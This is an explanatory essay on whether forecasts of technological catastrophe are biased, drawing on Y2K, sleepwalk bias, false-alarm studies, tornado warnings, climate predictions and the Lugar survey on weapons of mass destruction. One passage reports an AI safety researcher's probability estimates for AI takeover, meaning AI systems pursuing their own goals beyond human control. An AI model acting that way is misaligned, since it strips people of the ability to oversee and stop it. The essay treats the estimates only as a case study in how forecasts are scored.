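# Bias in forecasts of technological catastrophe, and how to correct for institutional response

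## What it means for a catastrophe forecast to be biased

A forecast of technological catastrophe is an estimate of how likely a technology is to cause harm on a very large scale. Scientists, officials and campaigners have made such forecasts about nuclear weapons, computer failures, engineered viruses and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the disasters they described never happened. A common explanation is that forecasters tend to be too pessimistic because they forget that governments, firms and the public act once they know of a danger. If that is right, readers should assume the true probability is somewhat lower than the next such forecast states.

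A predicted disaster may not happen because forecasters overestimated the danger, because people acted in time, or because of luck. These explanations call for different corrections, but the absence of a disaster is not enough to tell them apart.

In the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, engineers feared that many older computer programs would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored the year as two digits and would take the new year for 1900. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem. Afterwards, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted hundreds of faults but no serious disruption in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The committee judged the money well spent, but it also found that part of the danger had probably never existed. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors built into equipment)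 to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 brought the expected rate down to 0.001%.

Repairs and a mistaken estimate each partly explain why there was so little disruption, but the committee did not try to work out how much each contributed. The committee was also a less than neutral judge of the spending, because it had urged people to prepare throughout its existence. The record of faults is incomplete too, because 32 countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre while reliable news services were reporting faults there. It is also unclear which forecast failed. Some survivalists expected the end of civilisation, but the committee had called such predictions greatly exaggerated in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, almost a year before 1 January 2000.

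### Forecasts, warnings and conditional forecasts

Much of the confusion comes from treating forecasts, warnings and conditional forecasts as the same kind of statement. A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is, all things considered, including what people will do about it. A commuter who gives herself a one-in-twenty chance of missing the 8:15 train has allowed for running if she is late. A *warning* is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, if nobody takes further action, such as "You'll miss your train" shouted up the stairs at eight o'clock. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event in a stated circumstance. For example, the commuter's chance of missing the train might be one in three if the buses are on strike.

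If she then catches the train, the person who shouted was not mistaken. The shout may be the reason she caught it.

In public argument, conditional forecasts are easily quoted without their conditions. Around 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow argued in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that there were two possibilities. Either the nuclear powers would accept limits on their weapons, starting with an agreement to stop tests, and run some risk in doing so, or they would reach no agreement. In that case, the arms race would speed up, other countries would join in, and within ten years at most some of the bombs would go off. He called this last outcome a certainty. Quoted alone, it is a forecast that failed badly, but in context it is a warning about what would happen without an agreement. The warning is hard to score because the United States, the Soviet Union and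 Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963 and went on building weapons, so events didn't clearly match either of Snow's alternatives.

The same thing happens with AI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto about the risk of an AI takeover, meaning a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. As Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported, Christiano put the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. That is a conditional forecast. He hoped the real figure was lower, because he hoped governments would brake, though he thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even then. The line under the headline of Wells's article reads "AI will probably kill most of us". The condition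 has gone, and a loss of control has turned into a death toll. (Christiano did also say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, so the line did not come from nowhere.)

About a week later, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Because he treated the race as a separate case, the 10% seems to be a forecast of what will actually happen, with some caution by developers already included. Anyone scoring Christiano in 2029 will have to decide which of these statements to score and will need to know how fast development went.

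### Bias and calibration

*Bias* is error that tends in the same direction across many forecasts. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is biased, and a cook who knows this can subtract 50 grams from each reading. A scale that reads up to 50 grams too high or too low at random has scatter but no bias, and subtracting a fixed amount won't make it more accurate.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance of rain, and the same agreement holds for every other stated probability. Bickel and Kim (2008) tested the calibration of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, using 14 months of forecasts for 42 places. The channel's same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance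 of rain 4,930 times. It rained on about 270 of those occasions (5.5%), whereas good calibration would have meant nearly 1,000.

Bickel and Kim measure bias as the average forecast minus the observed frequency. The channel's same-day forecasts averaged 23.2% and rain fell 18.0% of the time, so they overstated the chance of rain by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Subtracting five points from every forecast would have improved the low ones but worsened the near-term forecasts between 40% and 90%, which were already well calibrated. Skill also requires more than good calibration. Rain fell on roughly 21% of the days in the sample, so a forecaster who said "21%" every morning would have been close to perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

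Bickel and Kim had two advantages over people who study catastrophes: they had about 169,000 forecasts to work with, and nobody who heard a forecast of rain could prevent the rain.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict a disaster often underestimate how much others will do to avoid it once they see it coming. He called this *sleepwalk bias*. His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, various predictions of environmental disaster and exhausted resources, and Y2K. These examples illustrate his hypothesis, but he did not count cases to test it.

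He suggested two causes. One is that most people extend a trend without working out how others will react to it, because extending it is easy and modeling the reaction is hard. To model the reaction, a forecaster has to ask who will notice the trend, what they could do, whether they would agree to do it and whether it would work.

The other cause is that people slide between predicting and warning, often without noticing. There may be a motive for the slide as well. Everyone knows that somebody will do something about a serious danger, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" does not alarm an audience much. A flat prediction of disaster alarms it more, and may for that reason bring about the action that makes it false. (*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional predictions as a way around this.)

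The right correction depends on the cause. A forecast needs marking down if the forecaster extended a trend and forgot to account for the reaction. Someone who issued a warning that others mistook for a forecast may have made no error, and in that case only the label needs correcting. A reader of the post defended Thomas Malthus, the economist remembered for predicting that the world would run out of food, on these grounds. According to this reader, Malthus said that it would happen if population grew without limit, but also that this need not happen.

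Schubert called the bias a *pro tanto* reason (one that other reasons can outweigh) to worry somewhat less about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He thought that people who study such risks professionally might share the bias, might have overcome it, or might even have overcorrected. He distinguished his view from a "law" proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert claimed only that sleepwalking happens less often than people expect, and he listed conditions that make it more likely, such as a disaster that arrives too fast for anyone to react.

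Readers replied with counterexamples. Diplomats failed to prevent the First World War, even though the crisis that led to it lasted more than a month, which should have given them enough time. One reader said that before the 2008 financial crisis, private traders felt free to be reckless because they assumed the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Schubert answered that such cases might show only that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, which he had never denied. They would count as bias in the opposite direction only if someone had wrongly predicted that the responsible people would act. By that standard 2008 is the better counterexample, because the traders' mistake, as the reader described it, was to count on a response. Whether 1914 qualifies depends on what observers expected that July.

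Another reader objected to counting the Cold War as a disaster that people foresaw and avoided, because avoiding it seems to have been at least partly luck. Nuclear weapons were nearly launched several times, and then the Soviet Union collapsed peacefully, which surprised most people.

Schubert also guessed that people don't distinguish enough between the dangers society is likely to sleepwalk into and those it isn't, and so expect a moderate amount of sleepwalking everywhere. If so, forecasts will be too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others, even if they are too pessimistic on average. Applying a single discount to all of them would repeat the mistake of taking five points off every rain forecast.

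### The arithmetic of a forecast

A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

P(catastrophe) = P(hazard) × [P(adequate response) × P(harm given response) + P(no adequate response) × P(harm without it)]

A catastrophe can happen only if the hazard is real. If it is, some chance of catastrophe remains even when people respond adequately, and the chance is larger when they don't. The forecast weights these two cases by how likely each is: P = h × [r × a + (1 − r) × b]. Here P is the probability of catastrophe and h is the probability that the hazard is real. The other probabilities assume that it is real: r is the probability of an adequate response, a is the probability of catastrophe with such a response, and b is the probability of catastrophe without one.

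Suppose the hazard has a probability of 0.5. If it is real, an adequate response is 0.8 likely. Catastrophic harm is 0.05 likely with that response and 0.6 likely without it. Then:

P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × [0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6] = 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08

The forecast is 8%. The warning is the probability of catastrophe if there is no response, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30%. Both numbers are correct. Out of a hundred independent dangers of exactly this kind, each with an accurate 30% warning, about eight would end in catastrophe. A historian who mistook the warnings for forecasts would conclude that they overstated the risk by 22 percentage points, four times the bias that Bickel and Kim found at The Weather Channel, even though the warnings were accurate.

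In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave both a warning and a forecast. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which he expected people to remove before the trigger was pulled. With a six-chamber revolver, the warning is a risk of one in three and the forecast is one in six. His estimate of the risk from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, about one in ten according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, is also a forecast, because he had already allowed for a serious effort to reduce the risk. Lowering it again because people will respond would count the response twice.

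The formula also shows that the absence of a catastrophe proves little about why none occurred. Of the hundred dangers in the example, 92 end without catastrophe. In 50 of these the hazard was never real, in 38 it was real and people responded adequately, and in 4 it was real and they did not. The response did not make the difference in all 38 cases. Without it, harm would have followed in only 60% of the 40 cases where the hazard was real and people responded adequately, so 16 of them would have ended without catastrophe anyway (assuming that a response never makes matters worse). The response therefore averted 22 catastrophes, and luck would have been enough in those 16 cases and was enough in the 4 without an adequate response, 20 in total.

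A forecast given as a single number can therefore conceal separate errors about the hazard, the response, and how well the response works. The table changes the example's inputs and treats the example's original 8% as correct.

| Forecaster's assumption | Hazard | Adequate response | Harm with response | Harm without | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 8% |
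| Hazard half as likely | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Response half as likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 19% |
| Response works poorly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Hazard and response both half as likely | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 9.5% |

The forecaster in the bottom row has a strong sleepwalk bias, but her forecast is still close to the right answer because she also underestimates the hazard. Correcting only for sleepwalk bias would lower her forecast to 4%, which is less accurate than her original forecast.

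Sleepwalk bias in the strict sense is an error about the response, but forecasts can also be too gloomy about the hazard. An earlier LessWrong post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, suggests one way this can happen, which is that many separate claims that some field is in crisis add up to an overly dark picture of the world. In the case of Y2K, all three errors seem to have made forecasts too gloomy. Analysts overestimated the hazard from embedded chips. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had probably underestimated how many repairs would be made abroad in the last two months of 1999, and that contingency plans in countries behind on their repairs had worked better than expected.

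The hazard is easier to separate from the response in the case of climate change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the risks had changed since his book, Ord notes that the world is no longer on the worst of the standard emissions pathways, in part because people acted. Over the same years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That range narrowed because scientists learned that both the most extreme and the mildest warming were less likely than they had thought. Both changes lower the estimated risk of the worst outcomes, but only the change in emissions is evidence about how people respond to a danger.

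Forecasts can be too optimistic as well as too gloomy. When Covid-19 arrived, the expert consensus was that a vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. People who worked on biosecurity expected governments to spend heavily on defences against the next pandemic, at least until the memory faded, and planned around that money. Ord calls the spending that followed disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

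## Collecting past forecasts and separating them from warnings

Marx, Y2K and the Covid vaccines illustrate how forecasts can go wrong, but people chose them to make a point, so the examples can't show how often forecasts of disaster fail. Measuring the failure rate requires collecting forecasts without favouring failures or successes.

The first step is to decide which statements to include, before checking how any of them turned out. One rule would be to collect every statement about the risk of nuclear war, including reassuring ones, that two named newspapers published between 1950 and 1980. A researcher who starts from famous predictions is in effect selecting by outcome, because predictions often become famous for being spectacularly right or wrong. The researcher should also decide in advance how to count a prediction that one person repeats.

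Each statement then needs a date and an event that a stranger could check. On the last day of 1998, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1998) described herself as "medium-worried" about Y2K. That was reasonable a year ahead, but no outcome could have proved it wrong. Leaving out such statements can bias the sample, because people who speak vaguely may be gloomier or more cheerful than people who name a date. The researcher should at least report how many statements the rule removed.

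The third item to record is the probability, in the forecaster's own terms. If the forecaster said "likely", the researcher should record "likely", because converting the word to 70% adds the researcher's own guess to the forecast.

Last, someone has to code each statement as a forecast, a warning or unclear. A conditional forecast is recorded with its condition and scored only if the condition came about. Two or more people should code separately, then compare results, ideally without knowing the outcomes (which is hardly possible with Y2K). Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) used roughly this method in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, which asked Americans what a "false alarm" is. Several readers drew up categories from the answers, and three coders applied them to every answer and met to settle their differences. Some statements will remain unclear, so it makes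 sense to calculate the result twice, once counting them as forecasts and once leaving them out.

### What coding does to Malthus

Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population shows how much can depend on the coding. Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while the food supply could at best grow by a fixed amount over the same period. After 225 years, the population would be 512 times its starting size and the food supply at most ten times. Malthus expected hunger, disease and other checks to hold the population down to what the food could support, so he didn't expect the 512-fold increase to happen.

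Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* failed if we code it as a forecast that population would outrun food and end in worldwide famine, but not if we code it as a warning about unchecked growth, because growth was never unchecked. World population has risen about eightfold since 1800, which is within the tenfold increase in food that Malthus allowed for.

Malthus also believed that extra food would mostly lead to extra people, leaving the poor close to bare subsistence. This was a claim about what would actually happen, and in much of the world it was wrong. One essay can therefore contain both an untested warning and a failed forecast, and a coder should enter them separately. Strictly, a sample that requires a date would exclude both, because Malthus named no year.

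### How samples go wrong

Most existing collections selected their cases by outcome. Critics of regulation gather failed prophecies, so their lists have a failure rate of 100% however accurate forecasts are in general. Advocates of regulation gather ignored warnings that proved right, which produces the opposite bias. The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, consisted entirely of dangers, such as asbestos, that authorities had been slow to act on. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

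Press archives favour extreme claims. Meadows complained that the media ignore warnings at first, which pushes the people giving them to sound more alarmed, and then make the warnings more alarming still once they pick up the story. An archive of such coverage will contain too many late, alarming statements and too few early, careful ones. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) provide some quantitative support for this complaint in *Apocalypse now?*, which found that predictions of climate catastrophe had a smaller presence online if they mentioned uncertainty. In their collection, 81% of the scientists' forecasts mentioned it, compared with less than half of the others. A researcher who samples by searching the web will therefore collect too many confident forecasts by non-scientists, and may blame scientists for them.

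### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough attempt to check a list of this kind began with *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers wanted to test a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a suspected danger before they have proof of it. Critics say the principle leads to many false positives, meaning rules against dangers that don't exist. (A false negative is a real danger that nobody acted on.) The details below come from *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's retelling of the work in the second volume of *Late Lessons*.

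They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Most came from four works. For each case they looked first for a verdict from an international scientific body, then from a national body, and only then at individual journal articles.

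A case counted as a real regulatory false positive only if the authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which high confidence means 67–95%. Bans and compulsory labels counted as measures, but decisions to do more research did not.

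| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The first of the four genuine false alarms came in 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight to devastate the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required a cancer warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The fourth is the US Food and Drug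 Administration's long reluctance to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs.

Hansen and Tickner's review shows that critics' lists are unreliable, since 28 of the supposed phantom dangers were real by the reviewers' standard. But it doesn't support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. They found that four of 88 accusations of false alarm held up. Calculating the share of alarms that were false would require a list of alarms, including the ones that nobody complained about. Comparing false positives with false negatives would also require drawing both from the same pool.

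The definition also keeps the number low. Millions of people heard that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, and large studies found no link, but the case doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the total from 4 to 15, which is too high because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The 32 undecided cases may include false alarms, which can stay undecided for decades because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category of "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

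The reviewers seem to have required less evidence to call a risk real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. He argued that in some cases they mistook a regulator's deliberately cautious upper limit for the true value, or a statistical association for a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try, but they remain confident that genuine false positives are few.

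A forecast may have been too gloomy even where the risk was real. Hansen and Tickner put acid rain in the first row of the table because it had damaged certain highly sensitive forests in the eastern United States, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. The same 1996 federal assessment reported that most forest ecosystems were not then known to be harmed. A prediction that American forests would suffer widespread death would have been wrong, but the table has no row for exaggerated forecasts of real risks.

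Regulating something also doesn't mean predicting a catastrophe. Nobody thought saccharin would cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, and of the four genuine cases, only swine flu and the corn blight involved anything close to that scale. The review is therefore better evidence about whether regulators overreact than about whether people who forecast catastrophes exaggerate.

### Seventy-nine climate apocalypses

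Rode and Fischbeck's collection, which is closer to the question, contains 79 predictions that climate change would cause an apocalypse, the earliest from 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without an apocalypse. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), published by Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers work, reports that about 43% of the predictions didn't mention uncertainty. It also gives the average time until the predicted apocalypse, which was 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and almost the same, 21 years, for the 68 made later.

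The failure of all 48 forecasts is less conclusive than it sounds, because almost no other result could have been recorded. Rode and Fischbeck point out that such forecasts are "observed only in their failure", since after a true apocalypse there might be nobody left to compile the list. The predictions are also not 48 separate tests, because they all concern one planet. How much their failure shows also depends heavily on the probabilities the forecasters assigned. If each had said 5%, the chance of no apocalypse would have been about one in twelve if the forecasts were independent, and higher if they tended to come true or fail together.

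Many of the forecasters were far more than 5% confident. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who has predicted environmental collapse since 1970, called it a "near certainty". Someone who makes several predictions with that much confidence and is wrong every time is overconfident, regardless of how the researchers chose their sample.

Other entries look like warnings. Prince Charles, now King Charles III, repeatedly warned of irretrievable ecosystem collapse if people did not act, and set a new date when the old one had passed. Rode counts him among the failed forecasters, but his dates were deadlines for action rather than predictions of when the collapse would happen. If someone says in 2010 that the world has ten years left to prevent a collapse, the absence of a collapse by 2021 doesn't refute him, because a collapse can become unavoidable years before it happens. Charles is still open to criticism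 for moving the deadline, since the second date implies that the first was wrong. How to interpret the 48 failures depends heavily on how many of the other expired predictions were also deadlines for action.

### When most alarms ought to be false

Even if a researcher avoided all these mistakes and found that nine in ten alarms were false, that would not show that the people who raised them were too pessimistic.

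Let *C* be the cost of a protective measure and *L* the loss that it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability of that loss if nobody takes the measure, which makes *p* a warning in the sense used here. Taking the measure costs *C* for certain. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. It therefore pays to act when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If the loss is 20 times the cost of protection, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster issues 20 alarms at exactly that probability, on average one is real and 19 are false. Responding to all of them costs 20*C* and prevents one loss of 20*C*, so it breaks even. At 10%, the same 20 responses prevent two losses on average and are worth their cost, although 18 of the alarms are false. In general, a calibrated forecaster's share of false alarms is one minus the average probability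 behind the alarms, so it can be very high without any bias.

The economist Talbot Page set out this reasoning for environmental risks in 1978. As the National Academies summarise him, a decision requires knowing how bad each of the two kinds of error would be and how likely each is. If the possible harm is many times the possible benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify action.

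The swine flu alarm, which Hansen and Tickner rightly list as false, may still have been right to raise. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of such a loss, the programme was worth its budget at any probability of a pandemic above about 2% for a repeat of 1957, or 3.5% for a repeat of 1968. If it could have prevented only half, which is more realistic, the thresholds double to roughly 4% and 7%. Officials had reasons to put the probability higher. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had fallen ill with a strain resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918–1919, and a new strain had never before appeared without a major epidemic.

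However, the sum leaves out the deaths that the vaccinations led to and the resources that the programme took away from other health problems. Both belong in *C*, and including them raises the threshold. The National Academies make the same point about cautious regulation in general, saying that it protects people only if it doesn't use up resources needed elsewhere or create significant new risks.

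### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes are one of the few dangers for which anyone has measured false alarms over many years. The National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in the United States in 2025 (National Weather Service, 2026). Despite the name, these are closer to forecasts than to warnings as defined above, because people can take shelter but can't stop the tornado. So if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, the alarm was false.

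The false alarm ratio was 76%, 74% and 77% in fiscal years 2003 to 2005, according to the agency's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006). The current official goal is no more than 71%, so the service can meet it with seven false alarms for every three correct ones. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that the service met the goal in 9 of 12 years.

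These figures show only that a tornado follows about one warning in four. They aren't evidence that the forecasters overestimate the danger, because a tornado warning includes no probability to compare with the outcomes.

A lower false alarm ratio isn't always better. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in spring 2011, forecasters seem to have put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning, and people had less time to take cover. This pattern fits a higher threshold for issuing a warning, though Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish the cause for certain. Harold Brooks and James Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), separate this threshold from the quality of a warning system, which is how well it tells dangerous storms from harmless ones. The number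 of false alarms depends on both, and a system that never issued a warning would have none. A researcher who wants to measure bias therefore also needs the misses and the stated probabilities.

Still, false alarms could do harm later if people stop heeding warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* by comparing parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between areas) went with 12–29% more expected deaths.

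They measured deaths, not how people responded to the siren. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet most respondents thought false alarms were rare, and their county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what they believed it to be after controlling for other factors. It is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

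*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a larger study, found no such effect. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who *believed* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

So the evidence is mixed, and it concerns a danger that many Americans hear about every spring. If false alarms do reduce trust, *C* should include that harm along with the other costs of raising an alarm. If the lost trust doubled *C*, an alarm that was worth raising at a probability of 5% would need a probability of 10%.

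## How pessimistic forecasts about weapons technology turned out

Specialists in weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons) have often stated probabilities in their forecasts. They have also given dates, many of which have passed. Their record is probably the best available for judging how experts forecast catastrophes, although establishing what they predicted and what happened takes some work.

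### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the Republican who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons. Eighty-five replied. They ranged from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, to Norman Schwarzkopf, the general who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Lugar left out serving members of the administration and promised not to attribute individual answers. The results appeared in June 2005 as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*.

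Lugar asked respondents for the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. He did not ask them to assume that governments would take no further action, so their answers were forecasts rather than warnings.

| Attack | Five years: mean | Five years: median | Ten years: mean | Ten years: median | Did it happen within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% | No |
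| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% | No |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% | Not as worded |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% | No |

By the summer of 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, and no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. No dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, had contaminated a major part of a city. This is only weak evidence that the group was too pessimistic, since a correct forecast of 29% still leaves a 71% chance of no attack.

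Most of the means are well above the medians because some people gave very high answers. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year nuclear question put the risk at 100%. They were wrong, and without their answers the mean would have been about 25%. But 32 of 82 respondents put the five-year nuclear risk at 5% or less.

Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study of the survey, could not work out where these figures came from. Somebody may have combined the medians as if the four risks were independent, which gives 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6), or 67%, for ten years and 48% for five. That would have been a mistake, because Lugar had just explained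 that the risks are not independent and cannot be combined in this way.

The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, then reported the 70% figure under the headline "Next Decade Holds a 70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act", according to a list of citations in an appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024). But the experts' median estimate for a nuclear attack by anyone, terrorist or government, was 20%.

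### Whether Ghouta counts

On 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400.

Lugar had asked about "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". Ghouta was a major chemical weapons attack that killed many people within the ten years, but it may not have been a "terrorist" attack. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but it was not their job to say who fired it. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, and the evidence points that way. Many people would call a government that gasses its own civilians terrorist, but Lugar seems to have meant something narrower, because he asked in another question whether "terrorists" or "a government" would be more likely to carry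 out a nuclear attack. On that reading Ghouta does not count, though it would if rebels were responsible, as the Syrian government claimed.

The nuclear question covered any "attack involving a nuclear explosion", whether by terrorists or a state. If Lugar had worded the chemical question the same way, the experts' 30.5% would have been a forecast of something that happened.

Booker and colleagues write that nearly twenty years passed without a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear event. That may be true of terrorist attacks on the scale Lugar had in mind, but it is plainly untrue of chemical weapons. Insurgents in Iraq also added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, though the explosions killed far more people than the gas did. It is fairest to record the chemical forecast as a miss, with a note that the result depends on one word.

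### How many countries would get the bomb

Lugar also asked how many countries that did not "currently possess a working nuclear weapon" would acquire one. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty, and the means were 1.8, 4.0 and 7.5.

North Korea, which carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, is the only candidate for a new nuclear state, and even its case is debatable. American intelligence had long suspected that it had one or two bombs, and in February 2005, around the time Lugar was collecting answers, the North Korean government announced that it had built some. If those bombs worked, there were no new nuclear states. But nobody outside the country could know whether they worked until it tested one, so it seems more reasonable to count North Korea as new. Counting it is also more generous to the forecasters, because it brings the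 result closer to their forecasts.

Counting North Korea, one new state had acquired nuclear weapons after five years, and the total was still one after ten and twenty years. The experts did well over five years, with 65 of 83 predicting one or two new states. Most of their longer-range forecasts were too high. For ten years, 60 of 77 predicted between two and five, and only eight predicted fewer than two. For twenty years, 46 of 63 predicted between four and ten, at least one predicted fifty, and only three predicted fewer than two.

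This is better evidence of bias than the forecasts of attacks, because almost everyone was wrong in the same direction and the error grew with time. But it covers only one period of history, and countries react to one another. If Iran had built a bomb, several of its neighbours might have followed, and the experts would have looked right.

### Criticism of the survey

Booker and colleagues object to how Lugar chose his respondents. He and his staff picked people they knew, whom one organiser called "elites", so the answers can't represent the whole field. Almost everyone also answered almost every question, although no one could have been an expert on all of them. Many of the answers on biological weapons, for instance, must have come from people with expertise in other areas.

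Lugar also did not define "major" or "numerous", so respondents who gave different probabilities may have been thinking of different events. That would make the answers vary more, but not necessarily make them too high.

The many answers of around 50% may have inflated the mean estimate. Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of all answers on the risk of attack were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the ranges on either side. They suspect that many in the 50–59% range were exactly 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and if the true risk is low, every such answer raises the mean.

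Critics have also questioned the experts' motives. Carl Bialik argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risks because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them prominence and funding. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggested a more innocent reason, that people already worried about threats to national security are more likely to make a career of studying them. Both explanations are plausible, but neither critic measured the effect.

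Lugar had co-written the law that created the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid for securing and dismantling weapons in the former Soviet Union, and he wanted more attention for such work. He said so openly, and he acknowledged that the survey was not a scientific poll. But Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and judged that only 14 clearly criticised its methods or results.

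### Sixty years of proliferation forecasts

The Lugar survey continued a long tradition of pessimistic forecasts about nuclear weapons. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviewed forecasts from 1945 onwards, using declassified American intelligence estimates and studies published in English. It concluded that most were too pessimistic about how many countries would get the bomb and how soon, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies.

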